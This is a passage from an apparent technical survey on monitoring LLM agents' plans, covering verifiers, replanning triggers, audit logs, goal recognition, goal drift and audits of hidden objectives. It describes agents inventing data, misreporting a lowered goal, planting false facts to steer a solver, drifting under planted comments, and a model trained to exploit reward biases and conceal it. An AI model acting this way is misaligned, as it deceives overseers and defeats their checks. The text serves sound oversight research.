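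They ran 2,970 episodes of airline and retail customer service from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used to test Soteria. They compared an agent that calls tools directly with two systems in which an LLM also plans each turn and verifies each proposed action. One of these two systems included additional rules from the company's policy in the verifier's instructions. Each system used one small open model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, for every role.

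Sah and colleagues calculate the safe success rate over n episodes as

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ),

where Rᵢ is 1 if episode i ended with the correct records in the database, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point. Otherwise each is 0. The table compares the direct agent with the system whose verifier had the policy rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier | Tokens compared with no verifier |
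|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

In the retail tasks, the verifier caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals, yet the model almost never completed a task safely. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't recover when their proposals are blocked.

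Their results only partly support this. Safe success was also close to zero without a verifier, so blocking didn't cause the problem. Blocking also did little harm to completion. In episodes with a verifier and no tool errors, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when the verifier rejected nothing and 18.7% when it rejected at least one proposal.

The verifier was also poorly suited to stopping many of the violations. In the retail tasks, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes involved invented or otherwise ungrounded data. In one episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for an account under the name John Doe with the postcode 12345. The search succeeded, and the benchmark counted the task as completed. A verifier might well have allowed this search, because it was instructed to approve every tool that looks up data. This may help explain how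 nearly every episode could be unsafe even with a verifier that had a 94% interception rate.

The system also overruled the verifier after three rejections in one turn, accepting the agent's last proposal so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 episodes, and counting them as failures changed the result of just one, so it doesn't explain the low scores. The rule would still be unacceptable for the disk agent, which could delete the exports by proposing the deletion three times. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a safer rule, under which the software permanently blocks the call and alerts a person when the retries run out.

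The doubling or near-tripling of tokens comes from the planner as well as the verifier. A verifier written as ordinary code would avoid much of that increase. Soteria's rule-based monitor adds almost nothing to the time each step takes.

### What agents do after a block

Newer tests suggest that blocking needn't reduce task success, although recovery is still a weak point. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On airline tasks, these checks made agents more consistent over repeated attempts. The rate of succeeding five times in a row, divided by the single-attempt success rate, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. A forbidden cancellation would fail the task anyway because it leaves the wrong records in the database, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to try something else. Results on retail tasks were mixed.

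Explaining why a call was blocked helps a little. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested five models with bare refusals and with refusals that included feedback. Feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same forbidden call less often. Agents later carried out 9.1% of refused actions properly, up from 5.5% without feedback. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

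Agents also give up too easily. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent, and reviewers found that 55 of 300 runs lost some harmless, useful work as a result. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a guardrail is triggered.

A verifier can also miss most unsafe behavior. *OSGuard* (2026) tested an agent on computer tasks with added hazards, using Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the guardrail. The share of runs in which the agent reached its goal unsafely fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%. Safe success stayed at 62.2% because the guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one but also stopped a run that would have succeeded safely.

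### Why agents complete more tasks with Soteria

He and colleagues attribute Soteria's higher completion rates on the airline and retail tasks to the verified plan, which shows a blocked agent how to resume the task. An agent that receives only a refusal has to work this out itself.

The plan also seems to help agents whose actions haven't been blocked. Without protection, Opus 4.6 handed many retail customers to a human and made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. A plan that lists the change as a step gives a hesitant agent clear instructions, and might do so even without formal verification.

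Other differences make it hard to compare Soteria with Sah and colleagues' systems. Soteria's monitor doesn't use an LLM to reach its verdicts, and its rules on where data must come from resemble the remedy that Sah and colleagues propose for invented identifiers. The tests of Soteria also used stronger models, a newer version of the benchmark and a different set of rules.

Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. On the file and document tasks in Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43, but Opus also completed fewer of them.

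## Monitoring execution and deciding when to replan

An agent can follow an approved plan exactly and still fail, because the plan depends on a forecast. The plan for the full disk assumes that deleting the logs will leave 12 GB free. If other programs write to the disk in the meantime, a person or program has to check whether the next step still makes sense. Execution monitoring does this by comparing what happens with what the plan assumed or requires. Soteria's monitor instead compares the agent's calls with rules, so it would let the agent delete the builds even if that could no longer free enough space.

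### Triangle tables

Shakey's sensors were inaccurate, and its actions didn't always have the planned effects. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described the first version of PLANEX, the program that carried out the robot's plans. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) presented a more flexible version. Replanning after every step would have solved many of the robot's problems but took too much computing, so PLANEX skipped unnecessary steps and repeated failed ones. STRIPS made a new plan only if no part of the old one would work.

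To do this, PLANEX uses a triangle table, which lists the facts that each step needs and where they come from. In one example, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. This is a simplified version of the table.

| | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go through the door | robot in room 1, door joins the rooms | | |
| Step 2: push the box through the door | box in room 2, door joins the rooms | robot in room 2 | |
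| Goal: a box in room 1 | the object is a box | | box in room 1 |

To check whether the robot can continue from step 2, PLANEX reads the rows for step 2 and the goal but skips the last column, because step 2 itself will make the fact in that column true. The remaining facts are that the robot and the box are in room 2, the door joins the rooms, and the object is a box. Fikes and colleagues call such a set of facts a kernel.

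After each action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. If the box is already in room 1, the robot stops. If the robot is in room 2 with the box, it pushes. If it is still in room 1 because it failed to get through the door, it tries again. If somebody has moved the box to room 3, which has no door to room 1, no kernel is true and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

PLANEX can also replace the objects in a plan. In an imaginary scenario from the 1972 paper, the robot plans to push a box to a window but finds another box already there, so it uses that one. This flexibility would be dangerous for an agent clearing the full disk. A generalized version of "delete builds" might be "delete any folder of at least 15 GB". If the builds folder were locked, the executor could choose the customer exports instead, since they also fit that description, and only the rule about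 customer data would protect them. An approved plan should therefore name particular folders, and the executor shouldn't be able to substitute others.

### Working back from the goal

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, point out that PLANEX and several later systems implicitly use the same operation, called regression. Regressing a condition through an action gives the condition that must hold before the action so that the original condition holds afterwards. For a set of facts C and an action a that deletes none of them, the facts needed beforehand are

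R(C, a) = (C ∖ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE⁺(a).

This leaves out facts that must be false beforehand. If the action deletes a fact in C without adding it back, C cannot hold after the action, whatever the earlier state. A program regresses the goal through the last action, then regresses each result through the preceding action until it reaches the start of the plan. It can do this for any finished plan, whether a solver or a language model wrote it.

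For quantities, the program substitutes the action's effect into the condition. Deleting the builds adds 15 GB of free space, so the goal of at least 20 GB becomes

free space + 15 ≥ 20, or free space ≥ 5.

Regressing this through the deletion of the logs gives free space + 12 ≥ 5, or free space ≥ −7.

| Point in the plan | Forecast | Free space needed | Folders needed on the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
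| Before deleting the logs | 0 GB | −7 GB | logs, builds |
| Before deleting the builds | 12 GB | 5 GB | builds |
| At the end | 27 GB | 20 GB | none |

The rule about customer data adds one more condition to every row: the exports must be on the disk or in the archive.

The forecast exceeds the requirement by 7 GB in each row, so the plan still works if other programs use up to 7 GB. If the disk has 9 GB free after the agent deletes the logs, which is 3 GB less than forecast, deleting the builds will still bring the free space to 24 GB. If only 4 GB is free, deleting the builds will bring it to 19 GB and the plan will fail. The monitor can detect this before the agent deletes the builds.

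Regression keeps only the conditions that the goal, the preconditions and the stated rules require, so it misses some changes that would matter to the person who approved the plan. Suppose a developer saves the only copy of a new release in the builds folder an hour after the approval. The folder is still on the disk and free space is as forecast, so the monitor lets the agent delete the folder. The software could prevent this by storing a hash of the folder's contents at approval and checking that the contents still match it before the deletion. The logs folder would need a looser condition because programs write to it constantly.

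The world can also change before execution starts. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) deals with changes that occur during planning. A plan that waits overnight for approval is even more exposed to such changes, so the monitor should test the first row again just before the agent begins.

### Five replanning triggers

A replanning trigger is a stated condition under which the agent drops or repairs its current plan. How the agent responds to the readings of 9 GB and 4 GB depends on which trigger it uses.

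| Trigger | When the agent seeks a new plan | Reading of 9 GB | Reading of 4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mismatch | the state differs from the forecast | new plan | new plan |
| Broken condition | the remaining steps no longer work | continue | new plan |
| Better plan | the plan has failed or may no longer be optimal | continue | new plan |
| Timer | a set time has passed | depends on the time | depends on the time |
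| Changed goal | somebody changes the goal or a rule | continue | continue |

A timer can catch a problem that nothing reports. If an archive job hangs, the monitor may receive no new reading to compare with the forecast, but the step's deadline would still expire. A changed goal needs its own trigger because the disk can match the forecast even when the plan is out of date. This could happen if the user asks for 40 GB instead of 20 GB.

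A better plan can become available after the agent has chosen one. Suppose the agent has responded to the reading of 4 GB with a plan to archive the exports, which has a metric value of 5 (lower is better). Before it starts, a colleague clears 1 GB of temporary files. The archiving plan still works, but deleting the builds would now leave exactly 20 GB free, with a metric value of 1. A monitor that checks only for broken conditions would let the agent continue. One that checks for better plans would trigger replanning, and the solver would return the plan to delete the builds. But the metric doesn't count the loss of the builds, which the archiving plan would keep. A lower value is therefore a reason to show the reviewer an alternative, but not to switch to it automatically.

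Fritz and McIlraith designed a monitor called Monoplex for this trigger. It stores the alternatives that the planner considered, along with formulas for their estimated costs. When a fact changes, Monoplex recalculates only the formulas that mention it. In one of their examples, a buyer chooses between two markets. With invented numbers, the nearer market might cost 10 to reach and charge 5 per item, while the other costs 20 to reach and charges 3 per item. The nearer market is cheaper for four items, at 30 against 32, but if the order rises to six, the other becomes cheaper, at 38 against 40. A price change at a third market that the planner never considered wouldn't affect either formula, so Monoplex wouldn't recalculate anything.

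Fritz and McIlraith tested Monoplex on nine buying problems. After planning, they changed one fact or quantity at a time, which produced 2,574 test cases.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Monoplex confirmed that the plan was still optimal | 1,785 |
| The plan no longer worked | 105 |
| Monoplex requested a new plan, but the old one was still optimal | 340 |
| Monoplex requested a new plan, and the old one was no longer optimal | 344 |

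An agent that replanned after any mismatch would have made 2,574 new plans, 2,125 (83%) of them unnecessary. An agent that replanned only when a condition broke would have made 105 new plans and kept 344 that were no longer optimal. On average, Monoplex was 209 times as fast as replanning, though it was slower in eight cases. The disturbances were artificial, so these proportions don't measure how often real plans need replacing.

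### Bold and cautious agents

Reconsidering a plan takes time even if the agent decides to keep it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents with different levels of commitment in a simulated world where targets appear and disappear. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it considers another, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Cautious agents tend to do worse than bold ones when the world changes slowly, because they waste time reconsidering, but better when it changes quickly, because they abandon plans that have become pointless.

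In the full-disk example, a bold agent would ignore the 4 GB reading and delete the builds. It would destroy two folders and still miss the goal by 1 GB. A cautious agent would avoid this but might be impractical if a person had to approve each new plan. With ten steps and five minutes per approval, the nine pauses between steps would take 45 minutes. People would probably also approve plans less carefully over time, as Anthropic's testers did when they had to answer many permission prompts in one session.

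The disk agent can avoid both extremes because checking a plan's conditions takes much less work than making a new plan. A program can check the conditions before every deletion and interrupt the reviewer only when one fails.

An LLM agent in a basic tool loop is cautious by design, since the model chooses its next action after reading each result. It can change its plan at any point without announcing the change, so the surrounding software has no obvious moment to request approval. Tests from 2026 suggest that such agents benefit only modestly from frequent revision and don't reliably monitor their own plans. In Oota and colleagues' tests, letting the model revise its list after each step raised success by only a few points over a fixed list, and it's unclear from the figures how many of the revisions were necessary. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' agents rarely checked the current state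 before acting, and Göbel and colleagues' step-by-step agent gave up on some solvable problems.

These are good reasons to have ordinary software take the readings and test the conditions. Doing so also protects the triggers from manipulation. If the agent learned about free space from a text file, an attacker could write a false figure there and make the agent abandon a sound plan.

### Repairing the old plan

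After the 4 GB reading, the agent needs another way to reach 20 GB. It could plan from scratch or adapt the existing plan. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared these strategies and argued that a new plan should stay close to the old one, which they call stability. In their experiments, a repair program based on the planner LPG produced more stable plans than replanning did, and it could also be faster. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) deals with plans that divide large tasks into smaller ones. It notes that such plans can fail when outside events or other agents' actions break a precondition, which can easily happen on a shared disk.

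Stability helps a reviewer because the steps they have already checked remain in place. A common measure of the distance between two plans counts the actions that appear in one but not the other:

D(π, π′) = |π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|.

Repeated actions count separately, and their order doesn't matter. The rest of the approved plan is to delete the builds. Under the rule about customer data, these are the two sensible candidates to replace it.

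| Replacement | Distance | Further cost | Free space at the end | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive exports | 2 | 5 | 34 GB | kept |
| Delete builds, archive exports | 1 | 6 | 49 GB | lost |

The more stable repair keeps the approved deletion, even though archiving the exports makes it unnecessary. This repair gives the reviewer less to read but destroys a folder for no benefit. Stability should therefore matter only when choosing between plans with similar effects. Here, the agent should propose archiving the exports without deleting the folder.

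That plan would have worked from the beginning. If the agent had archived the exports first and other programs had then used 8 GB, 22 GB would still have been free and the logs would have survived. Repairing a plan can't undo a deletion, so it makes sense to put reversible steps first when the forecast is uncertain.

### Changes that need fresh approval

Archiving the exports reaches the original goal and breaks no rule, but the reviewer approved only deleting the logs and the builds. They might know of a reason to leave the exports on the disk, such as a nightly script that reads them there. The approval should cover only the effects the reviewer saw, so a plan with new effects needs a new approval.

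A program can apply most of this test by listing the facts that the new plan will change and comparing them with the list from the approved plan. If the new list contains anything extra, such as the exports leaving the disk, the program sends the new plan to the reviewer.

| Proposed change | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early because 20 GB is already free | no | the agent does less than the reviewer allowed |
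| Retry deleting the builds after an error | no | the folder and the effect are the same |
| Archive the exports instead of deleting the builds | yes | the plan now affects customer data |
| Delete the builds and accept 19 GB | yes | the agent no longer meets the goal |
| Drop the rule about customer data | yes | the agent could now delete the exports |

Lowering the goal to 19 GB has a cost of only 1, and the user might well agree to it. But the list of changed facts wouldn't show this change, because the agent would delete only the two folders that the reviewer approved. The program therefore has to compare the goal and the rules as well as the effects. Otherwise, an LLM agent could delete the builds and report that it had freed "about 20 GB" without mentioning that it had lowered the goal.

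Retrying can also cause harm. If an agent sends a payment and loses the confirmation, an identical second call could pay twice. The action model should mark such actions so that the agent checks whether the first attempt went through before trying again.

The reviewer can also approve a change in advance. For example, the original request could include "If less than 5 GB is free after step 1, archive the exports instead of deleting the builds." A validator can check both branches, and an agent working at night wouldn't have to wait until morning for approval while the disk is nearly full.

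### The Remote Agent experiment

The software that executes and monitors a plan can fail even when the plan is sound. This happened in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft for testing new technology. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how a program called Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft. Ground controllers gave it goals instead of detailed commands. Its onboard planner wrote the plans, an executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed faults.

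Replanning worked as intended. The team simulated a camera switch stuck on. The plan required the executive to turn the camera off, and when it couldn't, the planner produced a new plan with the camera left on.

About 20 hours after the start, however, the team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive was stuck. When the team ended the run, Remote Agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

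Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain what went wrong. Two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, were exchanging signals. To avoid waiting for a signal that had already arrived, a thread first checked a counter. The failure occurred in four steps:

1. The first thread checked the counter and found no new signal.
2. The second thread sent its signal before the first had started to wait.
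3. The first thread started waiting for the signal it had just missed.
4. The second thread waited for a reply that the first could no longer send.

This is a deadlock, in which each thread waits for the other. The programmers should have put the check and the wait in a critical section so that the signal couldn't arrive between them.

The fault depended on such unlikely timing that it never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground. But two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker that examines every possible order of events. The faulty code was written after that analysis, and nobody had checked it with SPIN. After the failure in flight, one group inspected the code and identified a suspicious part, and a second group used a model checker to demonstrate the deadlock, less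 than two days after the work began.

Validating the plan would not have revealed this fault, because it was in the code that carried out the plan. A disk agent could have a similar weakness. Its monitor might confirm that the builds folder contains no links, but another program could then add a link to the exports before the agent deletes the folder. Locking the folder from the check until the deletion finishes would prevent this.

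Remote Agent also had a safeguard outside its own software. Ground controllers or the spacecraft's fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. For a disk agent, a separate program could revoke the agent's access to the disk whenever a step exceeds its deadline.

Three days after the failure, Remote Agent met its remaining objectives in a new six-hour run. The title of JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) is therefore accurate, although success took two runs and some luck. The team had written a patch for the deadlock, but the project decided not to send it because they hadn't tested it enough and the fault was unlikely to recur. During the new run, other software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, and Remote Agent correctly aborted the engine start. Its record of the spacecraft no longer matched reality, but the difference turned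 out to be harmless.

### What to log

Another surprise came at the start of the first run, when spacecraft data indicated that the planner was searching for a plan differently than it had on the ground. The team eventually found that the file of asteroid goals on board differed from the one in their test system. The planner still produced a correct plan, and Nayak and colleagues present this as evidence that it could handle late changes to its goals. But the agent was also working on goals its operators hadn't tested, and they discovered this only from its unusual behaviour. If the software had logged a hash of the goal file before planning began, they could have detected the difference immediately.

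A useful log for the disk agent would record changes to the goal and the rules separately from changes to the plan. After the reading of 4 GB, an entry might look like this:

```
Time         14:02:31
Reading      4 GB free after step 1 (forecast 12, needed 5)
Trigger      condition for step 2 broken
Goal         unchanged: at least 20 GB free
Rules        unchanged: customer data on disk or in archive
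Old step 2   delete builds
New step 2   archive exports (cost 5, ends with 34 GB free)
Proposed by  solver
Approved by  waiting for reviewer
Files        hashes of the domain, the problem and both plans
```

An auditor can use the reading, the forecast and the requirement to check whether the agent needed a new plan. If the requirement had been 5 GB and the reading 9 GB, the stated trigger would have been false. The hashes identify the exact files, so the auditor can also rerun the validator. When an LLM proposes the change, its explanation is worth keeping, but the auditor shouldn't treat it as a substitute for the readings.

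The log should include checks that passed as well as those that failed. Otherwise, an auditor can't distinguish a plan that stayed on course from one that nobody was monitoring. If entries are regular, a deadlock would also be visible as a gap in the log. The log should include rejected proposals too, since an agent that asks five times to drop the rule about customer data deserves attention even if the reviewer refuses every time.

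The surrounding software should write these log entries to a place the agent can't edit. It can then detect any change to the goal file, whether or not the agent mentions it. But if the agent gradually starts to pursue something else without changing the file, the log will show no change.

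## Testing whether the declared goal is the one pursued

An overseer can rely on an unchanged goal file only if it describes the goal the agent is pursuing. A solver's goal file does, because the solver's search has no other goal. But a goal written by an LLM may omit or misstate what drives the model's actions.

### Who writes the goal and who acts on it

How serious this problem is depends on which parts of the job the LLM does.

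| Who writes the goal | Who chooses the actions | Is the declared goal the one pursued? |
|---|---|---|
| a person | a solver | yes, by construction |
| an LLM | a solver | the plan pursues it, but the LLM may have had another aim in writing it |
| an LLM | the same LLM | unknown |

When a person writes the goal and a solver plans, the only question is whether the goal matches what the person wanted.

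When an LLM writes the goal and a solver plans, any other aim the LLM has can affect the plan only through the files, where somebody can find it, but that aim needn't appear in the goal. Suppose an LLM had some reason to keep the logs on the full disk. It could write the correct goal of 20 GB and add the false fact `(customer-data logs)` to the initial state. The rule about customer data would then protect the logs, and the solver would archive the exports instead. A reviewer who read only the goal would find nothing wrong. This is another reason to have an ordinary program fill in the initial state.

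When the LLM that writes the goal also chooses the actions, nothing ensures that those actions pursue that goal. A mismatch can occur without any insincerity. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) uses the term "wrong-goal execution" for an agent that makes a valid series of tool calls towards a goal nobody intended.

A stated objective can change a model's behaviour without being what the model pursues. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models a persona whose objective was to "maximise quarterly returns", and varied whether concealment would preserve or forfeit the gains. A model pursuing that objective should conceal more when concealment preserves the gains and less when it forfeits them. With one wording of the task, the persona made both models conceal more in both cases. Concealment rose by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when it preserved the gains,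 and by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. This comparison was exploratory, and the models did poorly on checks of whether they understood the payoffs, so confusion may explain part of the result.

### Inferring a goal from actions

An overseer can ignore the declared goal and infer the goal from the agent's actions, which planning researchers call goal recognition. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) showed how to do this with a planner. The overseer supplies an action model, the initial state, a list of candidate goals and the observed actions. The method keeps a candidate if at least one optimal plan for it contains those actions in the observed order. In one example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. An observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Only I and K have shortest routes that include both moves, so the observer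 can rule out C.

This version assumes a perfectly rational agent, so one wasted step can eliminate the true goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) therefore ranks the candidates instead. For each goal G and observed sequence O, a planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that contains O, c(G, O), and of the cheapest plan that doesn't, c(G, ¬O). The difference is the extra cost of behaving as observed:

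Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).

The smaller the extra cost, the better the goal predicts the observations:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O))).

The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Bayes' rule then combines each likelihood with the goal's prior probability, which is how plausible the goal was before the agent did anything:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′),

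where the sum runs over all the candidates.

Suppose the disk agent reads the customer exports, at a cost of 1. The declared goal, to have 20 GB free while following the rule about customer data, doesn't require this. A rival goal might be to obtain the customers' addresses. Reading the exports would achieve that, and the only other way is a database query that costs 3. With β = 1, the calculation is as follows.

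| Goal | Cheapest plan with the reading | Cheapest plan without it | Extra cost | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB free | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Obtain the addresses | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.88 |

If both goals were equally plausible beforehand, the rival's probability is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. If the rival had a prior of only 5%, its probability is

(0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.27) = 0.15.

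Both calculations use the same observation, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, which the overseer has to choose. The rival becomes the more likely goal only if its prior is above about 23%. The choice of β matters too, since with β = 2 a prior of 5% gives a posterior of 0.30 instead of 0.15. Even 0.15 is three times the prior, which is a good reason to look at what the agent did with the exports but a poor basis for accusing it of wrongdoing.

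Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six domains. With an optimal planner, the true goal was among the top-ranked candidates in every problem once the observer had seen at least half of the actions. When the observer had seen only a tenth, the true goal was among them in 75% to 100% of problems, depending on the domain. The rate was 100% in a domain where a hacker might be trying to break into servers, vandalize them, steal information or do some combination of these. But the simulated agents just followed plans for their goals, and none tried to disguise what it was doing.

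### What goal recognition assumes

The method assumes that the agent mostly avoids unnecessary steps. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that real agents may not behave optimally, as the model's agents do, which makes their goals harder to recognise. They therefore learn from demonstrations how agents actually pursue each candidate goal, including their usual mistakes. This matters for LLM agents, which often depart even from their own plans, so an agent that reads the exports may only be looking around.

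The overseer also needs an accurate action model and a known initial state. If the action model doesn't include reading a file, the planner can't calculate how much effort that step took or determine what it achieved.

The hardest requirement is including the true goal in the list of candidates. If it is missing, the method divides all the probability among the wrong goals. An overseer who never thought of the addresses would compare the declared goal only with irrelevant candidates and might conclude that it was the best explanation.

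LLMs know a lot about why people do things, which may help them infer an agent's goal from its actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares several LLMs with a classical method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The classical method ranks goals by the share of their landmarks that the agent has already completed. Each method received a list of candidate goals, about 14 per problem on average, and could name several as equally likely. An answer was correct if it included the true goal. The numbers in brackets show how many goals each method named on average.

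| Actions observed | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% (1.3) | 67% (4.9) | 47% (4.6) |
| 50% | 69% (1.1) | 77% (2.7) | 45% (1.7) |
| 100% | 99% (1.2) | 97% (1.3) | 79% (1.3) |

GPT-OSS's lead at 10% comes partly from naming almost five goals per problem. GPT-5.4 still missed the true goal in about a fifth of problems when it saw the whole plan. Newer models are probably better, but wherever an action model exists, a planner or a landmark count takes little compute and gives repeatable results. An LLM may be more useful for suggesting candidate goals that the overseer hasn't thought of. Landmarks wouldn't help with the full disk, because no single action appears in every plan that frees 20 GB.

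### Agents that drift from a stated goal

An agent can also pursue the declared goal at first and later move away from it, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gave an agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. News reports and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards the opposite goal, such as maximizing profit, without directly telling it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget invested in line with the goal in a run without pressure, minus the same share in a run with pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

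All four models drifted from their goals. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models resist this kind of pressure. Over 30 steps, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four other configurations showed almost no drift. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini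 consistently returned to the right goal.

In a related test, the goal changed from low emissions to profit partway through. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models recognised the change and invested new money for profit, but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. If an overseer had asked these agents for their goal, they would probably have answered correctly, but comparing the portfolio with the goal would have revealed the problem.

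Some of the drift may have come from vague instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled when the prompt didn't state that the budget included existing holdings, but followed the goal when it did. This favours formal goals, since a condition on the whole portfolio leaves less to interpret. But changing the recorded goal doesn't necessarily redirect the agent. When the researchers replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one.

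Newer coding agents can still drift from a stated goal when they are pressured to act on a value they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 coding tasks and a constraint to follow throughout. In one experiment, the constraint required fast code that reused an earlier authentication check, but the files contained comments in favor of repeating the check for security. Over ten runs, GPT-5 mini never violated the constraint at the start, but by the ninth task it did so in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 never violated it, and Grok Code Fast 1 did so in only one run.

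The agents drifted towards security and privacy much more readily than away from them. Many people would sympathise with that, especially as another constraint required passwords in the source code. But anyone who can edit the files can write such comments. Someone could write in a text file in the exports folder that privacy law requires the immediate deletion of all customer data. An agent that accepted this would have a new goal, while its declared goal would still be 20 GB of free space.

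Agents can drift from their goal without outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a temporary subgoal can replace the main goal. For example, an agent that checks a team's answers may reject any answer open to doubt, so the team never finishes.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

A model might also have acquired an undisclosed objective during training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as models become more capable, because behaving well can be useful to a model with bad goals.

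*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tests whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. The paper defines a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including settings its training didn't cover. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked.

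They built a model with a known hidden objective in three steps:

1. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases.
3. They trained it to conceal what it was doing.

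The model also began to exploit the five biases left out of step 2 and new ones described in its prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, beyond the 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Two of them could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

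| Team's access | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data, autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| Weights, training data, autoencoders | 11 | 31 | yes |
| Weights, training data | 6 | 10 | yes |
| Chat access only | over 14 | over 70 | no |

The team that worked without autoencoders started the model's replies with phrases such as "I should remember not to mention" and let the model complete them. The completions referred to reward models, which gave the team a term to search for in the training data.

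The successful teams had an unusual advantage because documents in the training data stated the secret outright. In a real model, an objective might emerge from many small influences that no document describes. But Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained the model to keep its objective secret, which may have made the chat-only team's task unrealistically hard. There were only four teams, of different sizes, so their times are weak evidence of which technique is best. Still, a company that uses an agent through an API has about as much access as the team that failed. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a copy of the model so that others can practise on it.

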